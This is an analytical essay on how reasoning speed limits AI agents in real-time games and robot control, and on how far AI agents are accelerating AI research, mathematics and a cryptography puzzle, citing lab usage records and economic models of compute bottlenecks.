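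Li and colleagues also trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems that came with a token budget. One version earned a reward for any correct answer within 8,000 tokens. When asked to use at most 1,000, it solved 79% of the problems overall but only 28% within the budget. Another version earned a reward only for correct answers within the requested budget, and it solved 73% of the problems that way. It averaged 421 tokens instead of 1,892, and its overall accuracy was only about two percentage points lower, so most of the first version's reasoning on these problems was unnecessary.

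*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with the games Frogger and Snake. The game advanced one step each time the model wrote a set number of tokens, from 400 at the lowest time pressure to 50 at the highest. At the highest pressure, the game would advance once per second for a model writing 50 tokens per second, and 15 times per second for one writing 750. A model trained on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. The researchers trained another copy on games that kept running, gradually raised the time pressure, and showed it new frames while it reasoned. That copy lost 18% of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on a new kind.

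Even at the harshest setting, models that learned to reason under time pressure did at least as well as a model trained to act without reasoning, so the benefit of brief reasoning at least made up for the delay.

An agent also needs to notice when something more urgent comes up. Li and colleagues gave an assistant a long document to write while emails with deadlines arrived. The assistant missed 53% of the email deadlines when it checked its inbox only between pieces of work, but 31% when new emails could interrupt it, even though the model wrote no faster. Its score on the document hardly fell.

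### Thinking longer only when it helps

Salla and Stepputtis built a small control network that learns when to stop computing and act. Before each action, the network refines its internal description of the situation up to eight times. After each refinement, one part of the network estimates whether to stop. Training adjusts both the stopping choice and the action based on the outcome, with a small penalty for each refinement.

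In theory the savings could be large. If one situation in ten needs eight refinements and the rest need one, a network that judged difficulty perfectly would average 1.7 refinements. A network that always made the same number would need eight to do as well.

Across 12 simulated tasks, the real network averaged 3.3 refinements. On four control and robotics tasks, it took 31% to 44% less time per decision than a network that always made eight. Its average reward was higher than that of the best fixed number of refinements on seven tasks, equal on one and lower on four. However, its choices of how many refinements to make were far from perfect. On a task of picking up a cube, it scored 0.49, while a network that always made eight refinements scored 0.47 and one that got estimates of difficulty from the simulator scored 0.68.

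Making fewer refinements also saves little time when other steps cause most of the delay, which is another example of Amdahl's law. On a language task, the network made 49% fewer refinements, but the total delay fell by only 7.8% because the language model that first read the text took most of the time. Another limitation is that the simulated world stood still while the network refined its description, so refining for too long led to a penalty in training but never to a collision.

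### Reaction times

A person needs about 213 milliseconds to see a signal and press a button. In his essay *Ultra Instinct* (2025), Eric Jang, who led a team at the robot company 1X, estimated that language models could respond once or twice a second, mainly because they took about half a second to produce their first token. By his estimate, people in conversation respond to each other five to ten times a second and choose where to look or put their hands about ten times a second. Voice models took 0.5 to 1 second to reply after the user stopped speaking, which he compared to a phone call on a bad line.

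Models that reason before they act are much slower than this. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 6.1 seconds per response while playing games at its low reasoning setting. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 19 seconds at the medium setting. Some newer models score a list of possible actions instead of writing out a response. Pan and colleagues measured 0.52 seconds for one of these, Jev.

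The fastest systems are small networks trained for one job. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) describes a network that plays the shooting game Doom and chooses an action in 29 milliseconds.

| Player | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Doom network | One decision | 0.03 s |
| Person | Reaction to a simple signal | 0.21 s |
| Jev | One response | 0.52 s |
| Voice models, 2025 | Gap before replying | 0.5–1 s |
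| Person | Average gap between actions in games | 0.87 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | One response | 6.1 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | One response | 19 s |

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the time between actions for people and current models. It was 0.87 seconds for people and between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds for the models. The human figure isn't a reaction time, because players often wait on purpose.

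By 2019, networks trained for a single game could already act faster than people. That year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2. Their developers slowed them down so that they couldn't win by speed alone. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, and OpenAI gave its system a reaction delay of about 200 milliseconds.

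A language model can attempt a game that nobody trained it to play, but it may need many seconds per move. In *Orak* (2025), three language models took between 20 and 99 seconds per step in StarCraft. On an easy level, all three had perfect scores when the game paused while they chose each move, but only one kept its perfect score in real time. On a hard level played in real time, all three scored zero.

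### Paused and running games

Researchers can find out how much of a model's failure comes from slowness by running the same game at several speeds. Aggarwal and Welleck did this with GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting.

| Speed of the game | Games passed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| One-quarter | 17% |
| 1/16 | 48% |
| 1/64 | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

One of the benchmark's creators also played 20 of the games without having seen them before. That person passed 45% of them and took an average of 2.2 minutes per game, while Astra took 7.2 minutes.

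Slowing a game to 1/16 of its normal speed has about the same effect as making the player 16 times faster. An Astra that was 16 times faster might therefore do about as well as this person. OpenAI's Ultrafast service already runs an older model at up to 14 times its standard speed, so hardware might close much of the gap. It probably wouldn't close all of it, because part of each delay comes from reading the screenshot and passing messages back and forth. The human result also comes from only one person playing 20 games, which is a weak basis for comparison.

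Extra reasoning barely helped Astra when the games ran at normal speed. It passed 8% of them at its low reasoning setting and 9% at its highest. When the games paused, the gap was wider, at 58% and 75%, as expected from the stopping rule.

Pan and colleagues found that time pressure can reverse which of two models does better. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of six games when the games paused while the models decided, but when the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Fast but poor decisions aren't enough either, since none of the 13 models tested averaged more than 17 points.

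People don't always outperform AI models when time is limited. Tang and colleagues tested 12 models and 27 people on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction or reserving a seat before someone else takes it. In the games, people succeeded in 72% of their attempts and the best model in 32%. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%.

The researchers attribute the result to the web tasks' detailed and unfamiliar rules, which a model can take in much faster than a person can. This fits with models' large advantage in reading speed. The participants were also new to the websites, and someone who books seats for a living would presumably do much better. Still, the result means that a deadline can favour either models or people, depending on whether the time is spent reading or reacting.

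The same experiment included a test that removed differences in hardware by advancing the game clock one second for every 64 tokens a model wrote. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70% of the tasks when the game paused while it reasoned, 30% with the token-based clock and 14% in real time. Reducing its reasoning effort to low raised its success rate with the token-based clock to 44%. In one failure, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that it had 10 seconds to make a move in a board game, then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking the coordinates.

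### Letting a program do the fast part

A slow model can act quickly by writing a program to act for it. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra run code, it passed 31% of the games that keep running while it thinks, up from 9% without code. In one game, the player has to type a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Astra wrote a script that found each key on the screen and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, about as fast as a person can react to a simple signal.

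Zhao and colleagues' AutoPILOT system makes this the normal way to play. In a single response, the model can choose one action, write a sequence of actions, or write a short program that monitors the screen and presses keys for up to two minutes. The program returns control to the model when it finishes or encounters something it can't handle. AutoPILOT also stops the program if the screen changes abruptly.

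The researchers compared AutoPILOT with VISTA, an earlier system that allows one action per response, on 120 browser games. With GPT-6.1 Sol in both systems, AutoPILOT won 69% of games and VISTA won 38% when the games ran without pausing. In games that a player soon loses by doing nothing, AutoPILOT won 63% and VISTA won 17%. Pausing the games raised AutoPILOT's win rate by 4.5 percentage points and VISTA's by 17.8.

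Faster token generation matters much less in this arrangement. On the games that keep moving without input, raising the simulated speed from 10 to 200 tokens per second increased AutoPILOT's success rate from 55% to 64%. A faster model finishes writing the program sooner, but the program's running speed doesn't depend on how quickly it was written.

However, AutoPILOT usually had to lose and restart before it won. In the games that punish inaction, it won only 12% of the time without a restart, little better than VISTA's 8%, but 54% with up to 20 restarts. Losing while the program improves is acceptable in a game, but a car or a surgical robot can't learn this way except in a simulator.

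Pan and colleagues also had the slower model, GPT-6.1 Sol, do its thinking between games. It studied Jev's mistakes, tried out corrections in paused copies, and wrote instructions for Jev to follow next time. After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help from the slower model during play. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which one process keeps planning while another acts on the plan so far.

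### Slow planners and fast controllers in robots

Robots often divide the work in a similar way. A planner, which may be a language model, chooses what to do next, such as walking to a table or reaching for a cup. A controller, often a much smaller network, reads the joint sensors and corrects the motors many times a second.

Suppose a robot walks at one metre per second and its planner takes six seconds to respond. The robot covers six metres before the next instruction arrives. Its controller can keep it from falling over, but the old plan has to work for all six metres. Following an old plan is easy in an empty corridor but dangerous in a crowd, so the planner's speed matters most when the surroundings change quickly.

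Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a trained controller. Performance is improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026) ranked two language models first and second in an index of robot-control tests, ahead of every network designed for robots, though Playground still describes robots as slow.

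*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models by having them control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its notes and the code it had written, and was then tested in new scenes. A good score on a simulated test doesn't by itself show that a model is fast enough to control a real robot, because a simulator can pause while the model computes its next action. A real robot may lose its balance or drop what it is holding while it waits.

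Models are already much faster than people at preparing a robot for a task. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 connected to a robot dog and programmed it. On every task that at least one human team had completed, the model was at least ten times faster. The comparison excluded the time a person took to fetch a ball with the finished controller, which depends partly on how fast the dog can walk.

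### Delays that faster thinking can't remove

The time between an event and a completed response has several parts:

response time = sensing + thinking + sending the command + movement

Running a model faster shortens only its thinking time. Each step of an AutoPILOT program takes about 0.4 seconds, half to hold down a key and half to capture the next screenshot and read the state of the game. The language model is idle during that time, so a faster one couldn't shorten it. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, models saw one picture per second while people watched the screen continuously. An enemy could change direction between two pictures, and even a model that thought instantly would have missed it. Some of the models' deficit in games therefore comes from seeing less of the game than people did.

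Movement can take up all the available time. A cup that falls from a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in 0.39 seconds. A robot hand that speeds up and slows down at 10 metres per second squared needs 0.45 seconds to move half a metre and stop, so it would miss the cup from that distance even if the robot saw and thought instantly. With motors that accelerate the hand twice as hard, the movement takes 0.32 seconds, which leaves about 0.07 seconds for sensing and thinking. A model could write about 50 tokens in that time at 750 tokens per second, or three or four at 50 tokens per second. A trained controller that needs 29 milliseconds would have time to spare. Faster thinking makes no difference here until the motors improve, but after that it can decide whether the robot catches the cup.

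Other physical processes are slow enough for any model to keep up with, as long as it notices when it needs to act. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, an agent tutored a student while a dish cooked. The dish came out right 27% of the time when the agent checked on it only after finishing a problem, and 94% of the time when events in the kitchen could interrupt the tutoring. The cooking time was the same in both cases.

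## Research speed when experiments also need time and computing

AI researchers spend part of their time waiting for training runs, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the runs. AI companies have begun to publish records of how much of their research they hand to agents. In these records, activity has risen many times more than measured progress.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research department was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. At customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of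 agent time per day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

Running time is a poor measure of research output. Four agents that run for about six hours each add up to 3.1 workdays, whether they solve a problem or spend the day waiting for tests and repeating a mistake. A new model that did the same work twice as fast would halve the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands over, not the number of researchers its agents could replace. Counts of output tokens have the same weakness. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, but that doesn't mean research went 56 times faster.

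Success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out the unclear cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours. An agent may have finished such a task much sooner. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described the four to eight hours as the time the agents took.

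The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) covers a November update from OpenAI, which reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

If a person had to redo from scratch every task the agents failed, these rates would limit the speed-up to about 1.9 times on the shorter tasks and 1.5 times on the longer ones, even if the agents worked instantly. These limits are too low, since a short correction is often enough to fix a failed task.

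The rates also vary widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

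OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its staff. A team that loses 30% of its computing and keeps everything else is unlikely to slow down by more than 30%, so if the researchers judged well, the agents were making their teams at most about 1.4 times as fast. This is weak evidence, because the question was hypothetical and only 101 people took part in the survey, but that limit is far below what the usage figures might suggest.

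### What other laboratories report

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with tasks weighted by the time a person would need. Claude supplied some of the ratings. The share could reach 100% without research getting faster, because it measures who did the work.

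In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a gain that used to take a year would take a little over six months. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, though, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

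In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

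Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true. Improvements tend to get harder to find, so a steady trend may need more and more research effort, and agents may now supply part of it. The models may also have improved faster after the October report. Still, a measured index deserves more weight than an executive's explanation of his own company's success.

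### More code than finished software

Software development shows the same gap outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This result is good but covers only one stage of the work.

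MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

Amdahl's law may explain why releases sped up less than coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times faster and releases come 1.3 times as often, coding would have taken about 36% of the time needed for a release before the speedup, and design, review, testing and decisions the rest. Developers may also have used AI to write less valuable code, such as small improvements they would once have skipped. In that case, faster review would produce more releases, but few that anyone wanted. The downloads suggest that less valuable code is at least part of the explanation.

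### A fast thinker with slow experiments

Suppose a research project takes ten days. The researcher spends six of them reading, planning, coding and analysing, and the other four waiting for an experiment. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster finishes the six days of work in about 86 minutes but still waits four days for the experiment. The project then takes 4.06 days, which is about 2.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast thinker couldn't finish in less than four days.

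With enough chips, the researcher could run other projects while waiting. The laboratory would get many more results per week, although no single project would finish sooner.

Most laboratories don't have spare chips, however. If other teams keep every chip busy, faster thinking doesn't allow more experiments, only better ones. The speed-up of 2.5 times assumes that a chip is free whenever the researcher wants it, so it may be too high for a laboratory without spare chips.

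OpenAI's records contain a small test of this. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, computing for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, so total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, but the company doesn't say how valuable those were, and the most useful work may have been on Astra.

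OpenAI also reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in August. Its supply of chips had grown a lot since 2025, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed. OpenAI expects progress to lag behind its activity figures because, as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of researchers' time, and computing may become a tighter limit.

Agents also use some of the computing themselves. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. If the share keeps growing, each additional agent will take a noticeable amount of computing away from the experiments it is supposed to help with.

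### How far thought can replace experiments

Researchers can think harder about which experiments to run when they have few chips, or try everything and see what works when they have many. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing and a laboratory responds by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2.

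When σ is above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits output. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined the two inputs with a standard formula:

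research effort = (γ*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is the computing available for experiments, *L* is the labour of researchers, human or artificial, and γ sets how much computing matters. The table shows how much research effort increases when researchers become faster but computing stays the same, starting from *K* = *L* = 1 and assuming γ = 0.4.

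| σ | Researchers 10 times faster | Researchers 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | None |
| 2.58 | 5.6 | 46 | None |

The row for σ = 0.5 is the ten-day project again. At that value, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, because the time for thinking and the time for experiments add up. A thinker who is a hundred times faster might speed up research by a factor of 2.5 or 46, depending on a fairly small difference in σ.

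Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. If companies keep their costs down, the amount of computing per researcher should follow wages and chip prices:

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

Here *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used far more of it per person. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, a company would use six times as much computing per researcher if wages doubled and the price of computing stayed the same.

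The second estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

The first estimate measures the supply of experiments by the amount of arithmetic available, while the second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If arithmetic becomes ten times cheaper but leading models come to need a hundred times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much.

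The first measure shows that companies bought more of something that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if it could replace expensive researchers. The second shows that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace experiments.

The better measure depends on whether small experiments give reliable answers about large models. If they do, a company can use cheap computation to run many small tests; otherwise, it has to pay for experiments that grow along with its models.

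The data can't settle this. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. For many company-years, Whitfill and Wu inferred wages from sources such as job advertisements. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

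Epoch AI later estimated that in the same year OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, so experiments used nine times as much as training rather than a third as much. This error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, because it would change only the constant in the equation, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a constant ratio is especially a problem for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed.

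Work from 2026 hasn't produced a better value. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They would like AI companies to randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing, then compare the results. Since this would be expensive, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

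*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out the computing needed for experiments and models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets AI systems do more work with each chip and also reduces the number of tasks that need a person. If the second effect is weak, more efficient agents will need very little computing for the tasks they can already do, but the tasks that need people will still hold up research. The paper acknowledges that experiments could also be a strong complement to research labour, so its results don't show whether a shortage of computing for experiments would stop the acceleration.

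### A laboratory with slower researchers

In one thought experiment, two laboratories have the same chips. Researchers in the first think at normal speed, while those in the second think and type a hundred times more slowly, so a day-long experiment seems to them to take about 14 minutes. Most people would expect the slow laboratory to fall far behind, so it seems natural to conclude that a laboratory with researchers a hundred times faster than people would pull far ahead.

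That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. With σ at 0.5, the slow laboratory is 60 times slower than the normal one, but the fast laboratory is only 2.5 times faster. With σ at 2.58, the slow laboratory is only about four times slower, because it can use its chips to try huge numbers of ideas with little thought, and the fast one is 46 times faster. The two effects are equal only when σ is 1. So if slow researchers would cripple a laboratory, that is a reason to think fast ones would help it less.

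The way laboratories divide their spending between people and chips can explain why the benefit of faster researchers starts to run out near ordinary human speed, which might otherwise look like a suspicious coincidence. If researchers were so fast that they spent nearly all their time waiting, a laboratory would hire fewer of them and buy more chips. It would do the opposite if the chips were often idle. Once a laboratory has balanced its spending, a shortage of either would usually hurt, and a sudden abundance of only one would bring limited gains.

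A laboratory with a hundredth of the staff can still follow one line of work as quickly as before, but it can follow far fewer lines, whereas a laboratory with slower researchers follows every line more slowly. AI could increase both the number of researchers and their speed. A hundred extra agents may duplicate each other's ideas, while one agent that works a hundred times faster can learn from each result before choosing the next step.

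The most important reply to the bottleneck argument is that a faster mind would run different experiments. To a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster than a person, a day-long experiment would seem to last more than three months, so the researcher would have good reason to plan it carefully. The researcher could work out which result would be most informative, look for bugs and try the idea on a small model before starting, and stop a failing run early.

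In the ten-day project, better planning that halved the experiment time would raise the speed-up from 2.5 to almost 5. If planning cut the experiment time to a tenth, the project would take about 11 hours instead of ten days, a speed-up of 22.

Whitfill and Wu's second model includes the possibility that researchers can predict how a full-sized model will behave from a smaller test. If a test a thousandth of the size is enough, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But this doesn't remove the bottleneck if their ability to predict from small tests stays fixed, because the number of experiments rises only once. For lasting acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

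Some improvements are hard to test on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that better methods reduce the computation needed for pre-training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. A method that works only in large models looks useless in even a well-designed small test. Researchers may also have found such methods because they were building larger models and had no reason to look for others.

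Some evidence suggests that agents are getting better at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while 2025 models did so half the time. OpenAI's agents already watch training runs for problems, which is one way a careful researcher saves computing. But high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and in METR's NanoGPT runs, agents spent most of their budget on experiments and tried many small variations. For now, the reply seems right about what a very good AI researcher could do but, judging by these records, too optimistic about what agents usually do.

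### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the next models will arrive sooner and may speed it up further. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better methods > 1

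The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a company needs to train a model of a given ability. Both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. At that ratio, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace.

The third quantity comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling the effective training computation adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, or about 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm, which the calculation uses. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation, switching to Opus 4.8 would have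 to make Anthropic's researchers more than about 15% more productive for progress to accelerate by itself.

The actual gain per point appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI in software engineering. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort by a factor of about 1.5, less than the factor of 2 needed to keep up the pace.

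Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the real gain further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average over a period in which agents improved greatly. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a gain of about 19%, and the condition was already met. The calculation also assumes that past returns to research will continue and that better methods work equally well in models of every size. It is fairly good evidence that the acceleration wasn't sustaining itself on average during 2025 and early 2026, but weak evidence about the end of 2026.

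A burst of faster progress could also stop by itself. If AI improves only one of two parts of a system, the other part will soon take up most of the running time, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements are also limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster. OpenAI's figures don't fit this very well, since its agents succeeded only 25% of the time when they wrote code to run and serve models. But that work may involve much more than speed, such as keeping a large service reliable, which is harder to test.

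### Mathematics needs few experiments

A faster thinker can speed up nearly all the work of proving a theorem, because that work requires no lab work or training runs. A mathematician or a model can propose an argument and check it by further thought, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal version.

If experiments are what slows research in other fields, AI should progress fastest in mathematics, and in 2026 it did. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had recently been resolved. During a wave of AI results, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. That annual rate was at least 16 times the previous single-year record of four and more than 65 times the average for those years.

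One of the results in theoretical computer science concerned the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices. This number grows roughly as a power of *n*, and decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, and in November released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better.

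These records measure how many problems were solved in a given period, not how quickly a model solves one. A company can work on hundreds of problems at once and make many attempts at each. If it makes 10,000 attempts at a proof, each taking a million tokens at 50 tokens per second, all of them can finish in about 5.6 hours with enough chips. At GPT-6 Astra's price, they would cost $500,000. An announcement that the proof was found in an afternoon would be accurate, but it would leave out most of the computing used to find it.

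Comparing the models' efficiency with that of mathematicians would require knowing how much computation the models used in total, how many attempts failed and which problems they tried but didn't solve. Human effort is just as hard to count, because hundreds of people may have worked on a famous problem for decades, most of them part-time. The high rate is still very strong evidence that models can make original discoveries much faster than people in a field where they can check their own work. Researchers who want an answer also care more about when it arrives than about how many chips ran at once.

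Checking can become a bottleneck even in mathematics. OpenAI released a large set of results on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised another fourteen that day and made further corrections later in the month. The first corrections were very quick by the standards of mathematical publishing, but where no formal version exists, readers still have to follow the argument themselves at the same speed as before.

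### An old puzzle in cryptography

A result from October 2026 shows how much the speed of research can depend on choosing the right idea. Some widely used American encryption standards rely on elliptic curves, which are equations generated from starting numbers called seeds. The US National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

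An internal Claude model found the origin of the ECDSA curve seeds in under half an hour, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a secret weakness in the curves much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

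The ratio of three years to half an hour, more than 50,000, overstates how much faster the model thought than the people who had searched. They worked on the puzzle only some of the time, and they were following an agency employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Searching possible phrases faster would never have succeeded.

The right idea makes the search much easier. If the starting value came from a clock that counts in seconds, for example, ten years contain about 315 million possible values. A computer can run the generator from each one and compare the output with the published seeds in minutes or hours. No step requires a laboratory, a new dataset or a large training run, and a match is easy to recognise.

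The half hour excludes the years of work that went into training the model and covers only the attempt that worked. Companies are also more likely to announce a puzzle their model solved than one it failed to solve, so a single success can't show how often a model would find the right idea.
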